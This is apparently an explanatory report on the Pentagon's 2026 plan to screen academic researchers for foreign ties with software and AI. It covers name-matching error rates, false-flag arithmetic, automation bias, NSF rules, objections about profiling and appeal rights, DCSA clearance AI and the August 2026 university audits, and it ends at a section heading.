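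A personal identifier would prevent many of these errors. Researchers can register with ORCID, a non-profit that gives each of them a number to attach to their papers. Some decline because of privacy concerns, as Porter notes, and many records are incomplete. A researcher who wants to hide a post in Wuhan can also leave the number off papers written there.

Professors can ask the database OpenAlex to correct its profile of them, but a correction may take months. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, reports that a request from August 2025 was still unresolved at the end of November.

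### Reading affiliations and funding statements

Once it has the right papers, the software still has to recognise the organisations in them. One university can appear under dozens of abbreviated, translated and historic names, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026). For example, *Does the Web of Science Accurately Represent Chinese Scientific Performance?* (2018) found one medical institution in Beijing under both "CHINESE-ACAD-MED-SCI" and "PEKING-UNION-MED-COLL". A program that recognised only one of these names would miss some of the institution's papers.

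Kallipoliti, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *From raw affiliations to organization identifiers*, compared three programs that match affiliations to organisations, using 1,374 affiliations that experts had matched by hand. Their own program reduces words to a common root, so that "University", "Universität" and "Université" become the same. It then looks for the most similar name among organisations in the country the affiliation mentions. Across the three programs and their settings, 91% to 98% of the matches made were correct (precision), and 82% to 93% of the correct matches were found (recall). The setting with the highest precision had the lowest recall, so a screening office would have to choose between more wrong matches and more missed ties.

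Some affiliations are hard even for a careful reader to interpret. One author's affiliation, in Shenzhen, named two separate organisations in a single long phrase, and a program that expects one organisation per author would miss one of them. About three-quarters of the experts' matches were to a parent organisation, often because the department named had no identifier of its own. If a government list named one laboratory within a university, a program that recognised only the university might miss the laboratory or flag everyone on campus.

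Software often misses funders that a paper names. *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications* (Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai, 2026) compared three databases with the papers' own funding statements. On average, 88% to 96% of the funders a database listed for a paper were correct, and Dimensions scored lowest. But the databases found only 68% to 78% of the funders a paper named, and they had the full set for only about half the papers.

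Rare funder names are the hardest to match. Dalsgaard and colleagues matched nearly every name that appeared in at least 1,000 papers, but failed to match about 74% of those that appeared in fewer than ten. So software can find the Air Force but could easily miss a small provincial talent programme in China, which might interest a reviewer more. Even a correctly matched name can mislead if the paper mentions the funder only in connection with someone else's work, as universities say happened in the House committee's report.

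A single flag may depend on several of these steps. A program that was right about the author 95% of the time, the institution 96% and the funder 90% would get all three right about 82% of the time, if the errors were independent.

### Where language models are in use

Language models already do parts of this work. OpenAlex uses a small one to match affiliations to institutions, and Dalsgaard and colleagues used another to pick out organisation names in messy funding statements. Zhao and Chen had language-model agents search the web for evidence that two email addresses belonged to the same person. An agent that can read a Chinese university's staff pages could save an analyst a lot of time.

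Language models seem to work best in combination with older methods. Tuccari, Giammei and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, tested five ways of matching Italian academics to their publication profiles in 606 difficult cases, such as two people with the same name in related fields at the same university. Combining a language model with co-author and citation data was the most accurate method, at 95.7%. Citation data alone did better than the language model alone. The test covered only academics in Italy, so the result may not hold for names in pinyin.

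Dalsgaard and colleagues had less success using language models to check their program's funder matches. In initial experiments, the models tended to confuse organisations or confidently give wrong answers. Newer models may well do better, but a screening office would need to test them on its own records before letting them confirm or reject a match.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Even a fairly accurate program will be wrong about most of the awards it flags if very few of the awards it checks have a real problem. The size of this effect at the Pentagon is unknown because its system has no public error rate and there is no reliable count of problem awards, so the numbers in this example are illustrative.

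Suppose that 1% of the 27,000 academic awards in the inspector general's report have a real problem, and that the software catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would catch 243 problem awards, miss 27, and wrongly flag about 1,337 others. Only 15% of the roughly 1,580 flags would be right. If an analyst spent four hours on each flag, the work would take about 6,300 hours, or a little over three staff-years.

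If the software wrongly flagged only 1% of the sound awards, the total would fall to about 510 flags, and 48% of them would be right. That share would be much lower if fewer than 1% of awards have real problems, which may be the case.

| Awards with a real problem | Sound awards wrongly flagged | Total flags | Flags that are right | Staff-years at four hours a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1,580 | 243 (15%) | 3.2 |
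| 1% | 1% | 510 | 243 (48%) | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1,373 | 24 (2%) | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 294 | 24 (8%) | 0.6 |

The rate of wrong flags matters more than the catch rate because it applies to nearly every award. In the first example, cutting the rate of wrong flags from 5% to 1% removes more than 1,000 of them, while raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% finds only 27 more problems. There would also be more wrong flags if the 5% applied to each person instead of each award. An award with two covered individuals would then have an almost 10% chance of at least one wrong flag.

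A system whose flags are right only 15% of the time could still be useful. Analysts would need 54 staff-years to spend four hours on every award. By reading only the flagged ones, they would find 90% of the problems with about 6% of the work. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on what happens to the 1,337 awards flagged by mistake. A short email to the university does little harm, but a student can lose a position if a grant arrives six months late.

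### Wrong matches and harmless ties

Each of the 1,337 wrong flags could be either a wrong match or a harmless tie. In a wrong match, the researcher doesn't have the tie, as when the software confuses two people called Wei Wang. A harmless tie exists but poses no real risk. For example, the chemist may have written a paper with someone at Fudan about a method they published in full.

Better models should reduce wrong matches considerably. Email addresses, CVs or earlier papers usually contain evidence of whether two names belong to one person. Developers can also test a model against cases where they know the answer, as Tuccari and colleagues did.

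Building a model that recognises harmless ties is much harder. The risk may depend on a private contract, what the Chinese partner does with the results, or what the professor intends, and often none of this is in the records. Developers would also need many past cases in which someone had established whether the tie did harm, but neither the inspector general's evaluators nor the House committee established this. A language model could still help by summarising what each collaboration was about, so that an analyst could quickly dismiss the obviously harmless ones.

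The rules also limit what a better model can do. A program that applies the Pentagon's matrix correctly must flag a recent co-author at a listed institution, even if every reviewer would think the tie harmless. A model that reads Chinese and identifies more funders will find more such ties, so the number of flags could rise.

Suppose a third of the 1,337 wrong flags came from confusing one person with another and the rest came from harmless ties. Software that never confused two people would still raise about 1,130 flags, and only 21% of them would point to a real problem.

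The two kinds also take different amounts of work to resolve. Porter allows one to 15 minutes to investigate a doubtful author match and puts security screening at the slow end, because the reviewer doesn't know the person. A reviewer would therefore spend most of the four hours in the example deciding whether a real tie matters.

### How people respond to a machine's flag

If an analyst checks every flag carefully, a wrong one only wastes time. But people tend to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it, which is known as automation bias. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads people both to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the software did not flag. An analyst might accept that the chemist in Ohio once worked at Fudan because the software shows it, or clear one of the 27 problem awards because it has no flag.

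The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes another experiment, in which people saw a risk score before making a decision. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity. If screening software wrongly flags people with Chinese names more often than others, analysts who trust the flags could make the same unfair errors.

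But automation bias may be weaker among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the machine's advice. Studies of experts doing their usual work found weak evidence of the bias or none.

A Pentagon analyst is closer to those experts than to an online worker. But checking a flag may mean finding a Chinese web page from 2022 and working out whom it describes, and people correct a machine less when doing so takes effort. Analysts could also trust the software too little. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using a system, and analysts who find that 85 of every 100 flags are wrong may start dismissing the other 15.

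Some precautions seem to help. People rely less on a machine if they have to make their own decision before they see its recommendation. An analyst could read the chemist's disclosure and CV and record a judgement before opening the flag. This takes longer, and the analyst would also have to read some unflagged files to catch problems the software missed. A quicker step is to make checking easy, for example by showing the paper's first page beside the disclosure.

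### The National Science Foundation's rules

The National Science Foundation already compares researchers' disclosures with public records, and it has published guidelines for doing so (NSF, 2023). According to the guidelines, its analysts had used two commercial databases of papers, Scopus and Web of Science, and the US patent office's records. Analysts look for affiliations, funders and patents that appear in these sources but not in the researcher's disclosures. They did this with ordinary search software, programming languages and spreadsheets, and the guidelines don't mention language models.

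The Pentagon would need more data than this to apply its own matrix, because a patent that a professor filed only in China would not appear in the US patent office's records.

At the NSF, only the office of the chief of research security strategy and policy may run these searches. Programme officers, who help choose which science the agency funds, may not search for foreign ties or let security concerns decide a proposal's scientific merit. If they happen to notice in a paper a foreign funder that the researcher never reported, they pass this on to the security office.

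The NSF also limits what its analysts may search for. They may compare all the people in a programme, or pick out awards by research topic or type of university. They may also look up everyone who has published with institutions in a country of concern. But they may not search by nationality, citizenship, or names common in a particular country. As an example, the guidelines forbid searching for researchers with doctorates from France, because that selects people by their background.

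These limits prevent an analyst from singling out people with Chinese names, but they don't prevent mix-ups between people who share a name. A search that treats everyone alike will still confuse a Wei Wang with someone else more often than it will an Emil Michael.

Before reporting a mismatch, analysts must check that both records concern the same person. The NSF accepts several kinds of match, such as the same ORCID number, the same surname and email address, or the same first name and surname at the same institution. The last test is weak for common names, because a large university may well employ two people called Wei Wang.

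The university then has a chance to catch such a mistake. The security office asks the university's research office to reply within 30 days and says that the university should take no action against anyone in the meantime. The NSF treats a mismatch as verified only if the university or the agency's inspector general confirms it, and no one may take adverse action based on an unverified mismatch alone. A university can usually tell its two Wei Wangs apart in a few minutes, so this step protects against wrong matches with little effort. It helps less when a tie is real but harmless, since the university can only confirm that the tie exists.

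Once the NSF has verified a mismatch, it may share the information more widely than DARPA says it shares its assessments. If the researcher broke the disclosure rules, the NSF may share it with law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Before sharing anything, the NSF must document that a person checked the facts, and it generally limits personal details to the researcher's name and institution.

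## April 2026: objections to the plan and the Pentagon's replies

When the plan reached general readers in April 2026, C4ISRNET quoted four outside experts on it. None of them called on the Pentagon to vet professors without software, but they disagreed about how much of the judgment to leave to it and what researchers are entitled to know about the result.

### Too many awards and too few specialists

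David Cattler made the case for automation. Until September 2025 he ran the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which screens people who need security clearances, and he now has his own consultancy. He says analysts need software to help them find the important alerts, because the Pentagon deals with so many institutions and scientists and receives so many redundant alerts. But he calls such tools "decision support" and would have people assess "context and intent".

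The inspector general's findings on understaffing support his point about volume, but his experience with clearances may be less relevant. People who apply for a clearance want access to secrets, whereas a professor doing fundamental research expects to publish the results. Missing a professor's foreign tie therefore usually does the government less harm than missing a clearance applicant's, so there is less reason to accept many wrong flags to avoid a missed tie.

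Cattler also told C4ISRNET that people can deceive a human reviewer as well as a computer, but that the two kinds of review are "incredibly powerful" together. Whether they are depends on how the Pentagon combines them. Suppose analysts and software would each find 60% of concealed ties on their own. If both went through every file and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would find 84%. If the analysts read only the files that the software had flagged, and recognised 60% of the concealed ties in those, they would find 36%, fewer than either would alone. An office with two overseers would be tempted to use the second arrangement because it saves far more work.

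Jeffrey Stoff wants more people as well as software. He is a Chinese-language linguist who spent 18 years as a government analyst, resigned in 2021 out of frustration with how the government protected research, and now heads the non-profit Center for Research Security and Integrity. He would give AI "unsophisticated, labor-intensive tasks", such as comparing the foreign organisations on disclosure forms with blacklists. People would check its work, because some harmful ties don't appear in any record a machine can read. In *Written Testimony of Jeffrey Stoff* (2025), he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the government had a "dearth" of analysts who read Chinese, and so failed to grasp the scale of China's efforts to acquire technology.

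He has a good example of what such analysts can find. *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026) identified 45 officially designated Chinese defence laboratories that have published with American institutions. (The House committee credited Eads in its own report.) Most of the 45 leave the words "defense" or "national defense" out of their English names. A radar laboratory at Xidian University seems to have removed them from its website too, except in a photograph of its sign in a 2011 news item, where "national defense" appears in the Chinese but not in the English underneath. Researchers from this laboratory and a Syracuse University professor wrote a paper on tracking targets with AI, and the professor had an Air Force grant for the work.

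The laboratory's English name alone would give a program no sign of its military role. But Stoff and colleagues also published the Chinese and English names they had found for each of the 45 laboratories, and once a specialist has compiled such a list, a program can check every disclosure form against it. Some AI systems can now read Chinese web pages and the writing in photographs, so they could also do part of the specialist's search. Stoff's argument for hiring linguists is probably stronger for the task of interpreting what the search finds. When asked about staff, the Pentagon did not say it would hire any.

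Better vetting at the Pentagon would also not affect most of the federal money behind these collaborations, because it comes from another agency. Stoff and colleagues found nearly 1,800 joint papers from 2019 to mid-2025, of which 313 acknowledged federal funding. They put the grants involved at $943.5 million or more, with nearly 72% of that from the National Science Foundation.

### What a joint paper shows

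Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities objects to the evidence the software would use. He warns that AI systems "trained on bibliometric data" (records of papers and citations) can inherit the assumptions behind the China Initiative's failed cases. He says finding a real security risk takes "judgment, context and proportionality", which software can support but can't replace.

Whether the warning applies depends on how the Pentagon builds its system. A program that only applies written rules doesn't have to learn from past cases. It can't come to treat a Chinese surname as suspicious, because the matrix has no row for names or nationality. It might even avoid one of the prosecutors' mistakes, since it would always disregard a position that ended six years ago, which an investigator might still count.

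But the matrix itself uses joint papers as a proxy. A recent paper with someone at a listed organisation triggers mitigation even if the two authors never met or shared data. A program would apply this rule as written to thousands of people, and a more accurate program would apply it to more of them. Smith's objection is therefore to the rule, and better software would not resolve it.

The Pentagon addresses this objection in its matrix by telling reviewers that co-authorship alone can't justify a refusal. The consequences are also much milder than under the China Initiative, since having to report foreign travel is far less serious than facing a jury. Federal law gives ordinary scholarship some protection. Agencies' policies on talent programmes may not prohibit scholarly presentations or publishing unless a listed institution or programme funds, organises or manages the activity. It is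 less clear whether this would help a professor whose mitigation plan requires them to end a collaboration.

Smith's warning would matter much more if the Pentagon trained a model on its own past decisions to predict which researchers its reviewers would ask to accept mitigation. The model's risk estimates would then reproduce the reviewers' habits, including any tendency to ask more of people with Chinese names. The Pentagon's phrase "advanced analytical tools" could describe a system trained this way or one that isn't.

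Stoff agrees with Smith on some of this. He and his colleagues concede that counts of joint papers "provide little insight into the nature of the research engagements or partnerships". He also told the Senate that the old focus on criminal cases had overlooked most of the threat, because China's methods often involve no espionage or theft as criminal law defines them.

He and Smith disagree about the implications. Stoff and colleagues argue that if the partner is a defence laboratory, the details of the collaboration hardly matter, and the American's intentions are "largely irrelevant from a risk standpoint". They want Congress to pass the SAFE Research Act, which would cut off funding for many such collaborations. To the objection that the results will be published anyway, they reply that if papers were enough, China would not need to send hundreds of thousands of students abroad. This only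 partly answers the objection, because students also go abroad for a degree or a better career.

Their position is persuasive for a laboratory that designs weapons or military radar, but much less so for a large university like Fudan, where a particular chemist's affiliation is weak evidence of what they work on. The matrix doesn't distinguish between listed organisations in this way, so the official who chooses the mitigation would have to.

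### What the Pentagon won't disclose

Gisela Perez Kusakawa, who directs the Asian American Scholar Forum, told C4ISRNET that the Pentagon had not said what types of data its new tools would collect, use and share, and had not asked the people affected for their views. She said this made fears of ethnic profiling worse.

The Pentagon replied that its "standard practice" is to give no specifics about the "criteria and weighting" of its threat assessments, whether people or machines carry them out. In another statement, it said that its tools "augment human expertise" and that the review process is "rigorous and fair". Neither statement fully answers Kusakawa's objection, which was about data and consultation. The Pentagon could name the databases it searches without revealing how it weighs what it finds.

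The replies also fit poorly with the Pentagon's earlier statements. In a September 2023 briefing, Nair promised that the Pentagon would carry out the review policy in a "transparent and consistent" way and said that it wanted feedback from academics. The Pentagon already publishes many of the criteria in the matrix. It may be keeping secret how reviewers combine several minor concerns, which sources they search, or how certain a match must be before the software raises a flag.

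The Pentagon has a reasonable security case for keeping some of this secret. If a talent programme's managers knew the software searched only English-language databases, they could tell members to list their Chinese posts only in Chinese. The Xidian laboratory's website suggests that some institutions already think about what foreigners can see. But secrecy can't achieve much where the rules are public. Anyone planning to evade the matrix can read that a joint paper counts for five years and look up which universities are listed.

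A researcher who wants to correct an error needs to see the record behind the flag. In the hypothetical case of Wei Wang, the software confuses a chemist in Ohio with a namesake at Fudan. The university can sort out the mistake in minutes if the Pentagon names the 2023 paper that caused the flag, but if the Pentagon says only that it found a worrying affiliation, the university has to guess which one. Naming a published paper reveals very little about the Pentagon's methods, so the Pentagon could tell researchers what it found and still keep secret how it weights its findings.

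It could probably say more about its data as well. Public guidelines like the National Science Foundation's would answer much of Kusakawa's complaint.

Congress has already turned down one proposal to collect far more personal data. The House version of the fiscal 2024 defence act would have required universities to disclose the birthplace, citizenship and immigration status of every researcher on a Pentagon-funded project, including graduate students, for publication on a government website. The proposal was left out of the final act, according to AAU's *FY24 NDAA Research Security Provisions* (2023). Vetting software could gather some of the same details from CVs and social media, and nobody outside the Pentagon would know unless it published a list of the software's data sources.

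### Notice and appeal

Section 1224 of the same defence act requires the Pentagon to notify a funding applicant whom it suspects of breaking its research security policy and allow at least 30 days to fix the problem. The Pentagon must also have an appeals procedure for proposals that it rejects on the basis of the Section 1286 list.

For most grants, the proposer is the university. In its February 2026 chronology, however, AAU says the Pentagon must notify an "individual" suspected of knowingly engaging with listed institutions. The difference could matter a lot to a professor whose university would rather drop them from a project than argue about it.

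The right of appeal also looks narrower than it did when Congress created it, because the matrix now relies on thirteen lists. If the Pentagon refused a project because of the Commerce Department's Entity List, section 1224 might not apply. The university could still challenge the refusal under the Pentagon's own policy, which requires the written reasons to be unclassified. But the Pentagon can change that policy without Congress's approval.

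Professors usually can't bring these challenges alone. In interviews for the Government Accountability Office's *Research Security* (2026), some universities and civil society groups said that an institution may care more about its relationship with a funding agency than about defending one researcher. Officials at the National Institutes of Health said that researchers could appeal without going through their institutions, but that nobody had ever done so.

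GAO also found a gap in the Pentagon's procedures that automated vetting could make worse. GAO distinguishes between ties that researchers properly disclose and ties they hide. The Pentagon has written procedures for reducing the risk from disclosed ties, including appeals against measures such as removing someone from a project. For failures to disclose, it had only a draft policy in August 2025, nearly five years after GAO first told it to document its procedures. Three of the other four agencies in the study had documented how they investigate such allegations and how institutions can respond.

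Software that compares professors' disclosures with public records would mostly turn up apparent failures to disclose. Some would be wrong matches, and others would be titles that professors forgot to list. The Pentagon would be producing accusations that it has no finished procedure for handling.

### Safeguards against discrimination

The CHIPS and Science Act forbids federal agencies to "target, stigmatize, or discriminate" on the basis of race, ethnicity or national origin in their research security work. GAO released its study on 22 January 2026, about two weeks after Michael's order, so it does not cover the vetting software, but it does show what protections the Pentagon had before it began looking for such software.

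GAO's staff identified five safeguards and checked whether the five agencies that fund the most outside research had them.

| Safeguard | The Pentagon | The other four agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Documented procedures | For finding ties and reducing risk, but only a draft for failures to disclose | Only NIH had documented everything |
| Demographic data for checking outcomes | No usable data, and no plans to collect or use any | Only NIH had usable data |
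| Several levels of review | Yes | Yes, at all four |
| Staff training on discrimination | Informal, with a formal course in development | Required at the National Science Foundation, in development at the Energy Department |
| Public commitment by leaders | Support for international collaboration, but no explicit statement on discrimination | Explicit statements at three of the four |

The last row may be slightly unfair to the Pentagon. One of Nair's 2023 slides includes the statement that the Pentagon "will not discriminate on the basis of race or national origin". GAO was looking for a commitment from an agency's leaders on a public website, so it may not have counted a briefing by the director of basic research.

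The lack of data matters more than the lack of a statement, because such data can help show whether an agency treats researchers fairly. Between 2017 and 2024, NIH received 657 allegations of improper foreign influence, 570 of them involving China. Most cases involved Asian researchers. This alone doesn't show bias, because China's recruiters may concentrate on scientists of Chinese descent, as NIH believes. GAO therefore compared how the cases ended. If NIH had pursued Asian researchers on weaker evidence, a smaller share of their cases would be expected to end in a serious violation, such as a hidden foreign grant. GAO found no statistically significant difference between racial groups.

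This is moderately good evidence that NIH treated people alike once a case was open. It is weaker evidence about who came under suspicion, since an agency that looked mainly for Chinese ties would rarely find ties to other countries. NIH also decided for itself which cases were serious. Most of the cases began with NIH's own staff, the FBI or a university, so they are weak evidence about software that confuses people with similar names.

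Nobody could run even this imperfect test on the Pentagon's reviews. Defense officials told GAO they lacked the staff and systems to collect demographic data, and that researchers might worry about how a security office would use the data. That worry is understandable. An executive order of April 2025 may also limit what agencies can do with such data.

The Pentagon could test for wrong matches without asking anyone's race. It could run the software on a few thousand researchers whose careers are well documented and compare the error rate for common Chinese surnames with the rate for other names. This would measure the error that automation is most likely to add, but it would not show whether reviewers treat a real tie more harshly when the researcher is Chinese.

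GAO recommended that all five agencies assess whether their safeguards work. NASA and NIH agreed, and the National Science Foundation said it would consider the idea. The Energy Department refused, saying it had designed its process to prevent discrimination. GAO replied that the department could not know whether it had succeeded without checking. The Pentagon did not comment. In April, it called its review process "fair" without having offered any public evidence that it had checked whether its safeguards work.

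### Whether vetting drives scientists away

Kusakawa also worries that scientists might stop coming. She told C4ISRNET that the United States should encourage talented people, especially in AI, to move there, raise families and invest in the country's future. Cattler, from the security side, said that the goal "cannot be to close the U.S. research system altogether". The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment gives reasons for both openness and caution. It lists a large pool of talent and growing global partnerships among the ways China hopes to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. The United States can shrink that pool by attracting Chinese scientists, but some of them will bring such partnerships with them.

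The surveys that Thomas cited in 2022 suggest that scrutiny frightens researchers. But researchers at that time faced the threat of prosecution, which is much worse than a mitigation plan. Anxious researchers may also still stay in the country and apply for grants.

Figures on where people work are more concrete. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace looked at about 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. C4ISRNET reported that 87% of them were still in the United States in 2025. Most of them therefore stayed through the last years of the China Initiative and the first two years of the Pentagon's security reviews. However, they were at the top of a field with many well-paid jobs, and some may never have needed the Pentagon's money.

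Stoff told the Senate that it is "too simplistic" to count Chinese scientists who stay as a gain for America, because China also recruits experts who keep their jobs abroad and "serve in place". That is a fair objection to using the 87% figure as proof of loyalty or benefit, but the figure is also not evidence that many of those who stay serve China in this way.

C4ISRNET also cites The Economist's tally of NeurIPS authors educated in China. About 30% of them were still in China in 2019, 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025. The Pentagon's security reviews can't explain most of this rise, because 28 of the 38 percentage points came before the reviews began in June 2023. The China Initiative, pandemic travel restrictions and better jobs in China may have contributed.

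The share could also have risen without any scientists avoiding America. For example, if 30 such authors were in China in 2019 and 70 were abroad, and the number in China grew to 149 while the number abroad stayed the same, the share in China would rise from 30% to 68%. Chinese AI research has grown enormously, so this probably explains some of the rise.

To isolate the effect of vetting, researchers would have to compare Chinese-born scientists in fields that depend on Pentagon money with similar scientists in fields that don't, before and after the rules changed. They would also have to include scientists who stayed in America but stopped applying for Pentagon money, because the military loses their work too.

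## June to December 2026: university audits and AI screening at other agencies

In the second half of 2026 the Pentagon pressed universities hard over their ties to China, but it's unclear whether the software Michael had called for in January played any part. The order only directed officials to identify or develop such tools where practicable, although Sternstein reported in April that computers "will now screen" academics funded by the military. In its replies that month, the Pentagon explained what the tools were for but didn't show that anyone had used them on a real proposal.

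Neither the Pentagon's August announcement of the university audits nor Harper's account of the results in October mentions automated vetting. This is weak evidence about the software, because the Pentagon could be testing a tool without publicising it, could still be choosing one, or could have concluded that some of the checks aren't feasible.

Two other government bodies give some idea of what AI vetting involves. One screens people who need access to secrets, and the other screens applicants for research grants.

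### AI in security clearance checks

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency Cattler used to run, investigates applicants for security clearances, decides whether to clear them, and keeps checking them afterwards. It is responsible for 85% of the federal government's national security clearance decisions, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

The later checks, called continuous vetting, resemble the continuous monitoring in Michael's order. A program searches public records and criminal, terrorism and financial databases, according to CDO Magazine's *DCSA to Harness AI for Federal Vetting Expansion* (2024). If it finds a recent arrest, for example, it can alert an official, who investigates.

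DCSA is adding AI to this work. In June 2026 Mark Nehmer, one of its analytics and innovation chiefs, told a conference that AI could cut parts of the vetting process from "months to hours", according to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. He expected that the agency would have to process about 43,000 clearance requests a year, roughly 170 per working day, because new purchasing rules encourage the military to buy more from commercial companies.

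Nehmer said the agency was trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and then give a senior analyst a package of evidence to use in reaching a conclusion. A small decision might be whether two records concern the same person, or whether a company on a form is the one on a government list.

The evidence matters because small errors add up. If a case involved 50 such decisions and the AI got each one right 99% of the time, about 40% of cases would contain at least one mistake, assuming the mistakes were independent. Many of these mistakes would not change the outcome, but an analyst who saw only the AI's conclusion could not tell which ones did.

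DCSA also uses AI to look for insider threats, meaning people who might misuse access they already have. In August 2025 James Shappell, who directs its centre for this work, described combining AI with "structured professional judgment", the news site MeriTalk reported. In this method, an assessor considers a fixed set of risk factors but makes the final judgement personally. The method could also suit research security, since the decision matrix already lists factors and leaves the choice of mitigation to an official.

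There is less evidence of how well DCSA's AI works. Nehmer did not name the AI systems, and Defense One reports no error rate. His estimate also covers the speed of only parts of the process. If a check took six months and gathering records took two of them, cutting that step to an hour would still leave a four-month wait.

DCSA has had mixed results with automation in general. It has enrolled millions of clearance holders in continuous vetting, but its wider modernisation programme has suffered repeated delays and cost overruns. Employers have complained that they can't see how the system performs. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in September 2026 contractors were pressing DCSA for data on continuous vetting, and the agency was gathering more information on how it manages and resolves alerts.

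Universities would be in much the same position as those contractors if the Pentagon began monitoring professors continuously. They would want to know how many alerts concerned the wrong person, how many led to action, and how long researchers waited for an answer. The Pentagon could publish all three figures without revealing its criteria.

### Why clearance checks are a poor guide to vetting professors

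People who apply for a clearance consent to an investigation. They fill in a long questionnaire about their lives and sign a release that lets investigators obtain their records. If they find this too intrusive, they can look for a job that doesn't require a clearance.

A professor who applies for a grant to do open research agrees to much less. Filing a disclosure doesn't give the Pentagon permission to examine the professor's bank accounts. Co-authors may not have agreed to anything, although their employers and talent programmes also matter under the matrix.

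The data also differ. A clearance file contains a Social Security number, a date of birth and usually fingerprints, so investigators can be fairly sure whose criminal record they are reading, whereas a scientific paper may give only a name and an employer. DCSA could therefore have very few wrong matches even if similar software at a grant office confused the chemist Wei Wang with several other people.

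Even when the records belong to the right person, a professor's are harder to interpret than a clearance holder's. An arrest or an unpaid debt is a plausible reason to ask a clearance holder questions, while a joint paper with a Chinese university is usually lawful and open. Software built to find unusual events in clearance holders' lives would need different rules for professors, many of whom routinely work with foreigners.

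Losing a clearance can mean losing a job, while a professor with a questionable tie to China may only have to report their foreign travel. But a person refused a clearance can generally answer the government's reasons and appeal personally. Professors mostly depend on their university to do this for them, so they could find it harder to correct a wrong flag.

DCSA's most useful lesson for the Pentagon is probably the package of evidence, which a grant office could also send to the university.

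### AI screening of research grants

The Transportation Department's work is closer to the Pentagon's plan, because it concerns research grants rather than access to secrets. The department is using AI to screen grant applicants for links to potential adversaries, according to *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* (Graham, 2026). The screening is part of how the department is deepening its background checks, which cover organisations as well as people.

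A program checking a start-up company might search ownership records for a Chinese investor or parent company, while one checking a professor would look at positions, funding and co-authors. A department that funds both companies and universities would need to test its software on each, because a tool that traces owners well might be poor at telling authors apart.

A new law may be one reason for the deeper checks. The Transportation Department gives research money to small companies under a federal programme that Congress has extended to September 2031. The department told applicants in its 2026 call for proposals, which closed on 7 July, to read the law for new requirements on foreign risk (U.S. DOT, 2026).

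The department's officials thought AI worth trying, but their decision to use it does not show that it works. To judge whether it does, outsiders would need to know how many applicants the software flagged and how many of those flags officials upheld after investigating. They would also need hand checks of a sample of the applicants it did not flag, to estimate how many ties it missed.

In November, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Flag More Than 1,700 Possible Foreign Risks in Research* (2026) reported on a Government Accountability Office review of small-business programmes at five agencies. The agencies had examined more than 28,000 proposals in fiscal 2024 and 2025 and flagged more than 1,700 possible foreign risks, or about six for every 100 proposals. A screening office might receive flags at roughly this rate, whether or not it uses AI.

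This is close to the invented example, in which software with a 5% rate of wrong flags raised about 1,580 flags on 27,000 academic awards. The match is a coincidence, but it suggests the example's workload was realistic. At four hours each, 1,700 flags would take 6,800 hours, or 3.4 staff-years spread over the two years.

The total doesn't show how many of the 1,700 risks were real. The agencies also used a mix of systems to track their checks, which probably makes their counts harder to compare. One agency might record three concerns about a company as three risks, while another records them as one. Small companies' owners and investors can also pose risks, so the rate could be quite different for professors.

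### The July list and the August order

While the status of its own software remained unclear, the Pentagon asked universities to look for foreign ties themselves. In July 2026 it published the current Section 1286 list of 130 institutions. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon probes 30 U.S. academic institutions for potential ties to adversaries* dates the list to 2025, perhaps because the list's title refers to fiscal 2025, but the Pentagon's October announcement gives July 2026.

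According to Hollingsworth (2026), in *Pentagon pushes 'zero tolerance' audit on foreign university partnerships*, the Pentagon accused the listed institutions of activities that "increase the likelihood" of American technology being misappropriated. An institution can therefore be on the list without anyone having shown that it stole something. DefenseScoop also describes them as institutions that the Pentagon had found to be misappropriating the technology, which is a stronger accusation than the Pentagon made. Hollingsworth's examples of listed institutions are the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, whose name shows its military purpose, and the University of Science and Technology of China, a large civilian university with many departments.

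On 17 August the Pentagon announced that it had told 30 American universities to audit their ties to the listed institutions. The audits also covered organisations associated with "rebranded Confucius Institutes", meaning successors to the centres that most universities had closed under government pressure. According to the Department of War, each university had to:

- complete an audit of "all identified foreign collaborations", whether academic, financial or research ties;
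- assess whether these exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, meaning technology that people may need a licence to share with foreigners;
- reduce the risks, including by ending "problematic partnerships";
- report its findings and actions to the Pentagon by 31 August.

Universities that did not comply could lose eligibility for "future federal research funding". The Pentagon may not be able to carry out this threat alone, because it controls only its own grants, not those of agencies such as the National Science Foundation. But its share is large enough to worry a university. It committed about $2.7 billion to basic and applied research at universities in fiscal 2025.

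Universities had 11 working days, including the day of the announcement, to meet the end-of-August deadline, although they may have received their letters somewhat earlier. To ask each of its researchers about foreign ties in that time, a university with 2,000 of them would have had to question about 180 a day. It could search its signed agreements and gift records much faster, so the deadline favoured looking for formal partnerships over looking for professors' undisclosed posts.

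The order also went further than the funding rules, which ban collaboration only on research named in a proposal. Under those rules, a university could run a history exchange with Fudan and still receive Pentagon money for a chemistry project with no Chinese partner. The August order covered all of a university's ties, so an exchange the Pentagon considered problematic could put the chemistry money at risk.

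The audits resemble the university-wide funding ban in the SAFE Research Act, which Congress left out of the 2026 defence act. They are milder, because the Pentagon first gave universities a chance to fix their ties, but they put pressure on the same partnerships. The Pentagon said it was working with the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers and with the House Select Committee on China, so at least some lawmakers presumably approved.

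### The universities' objection

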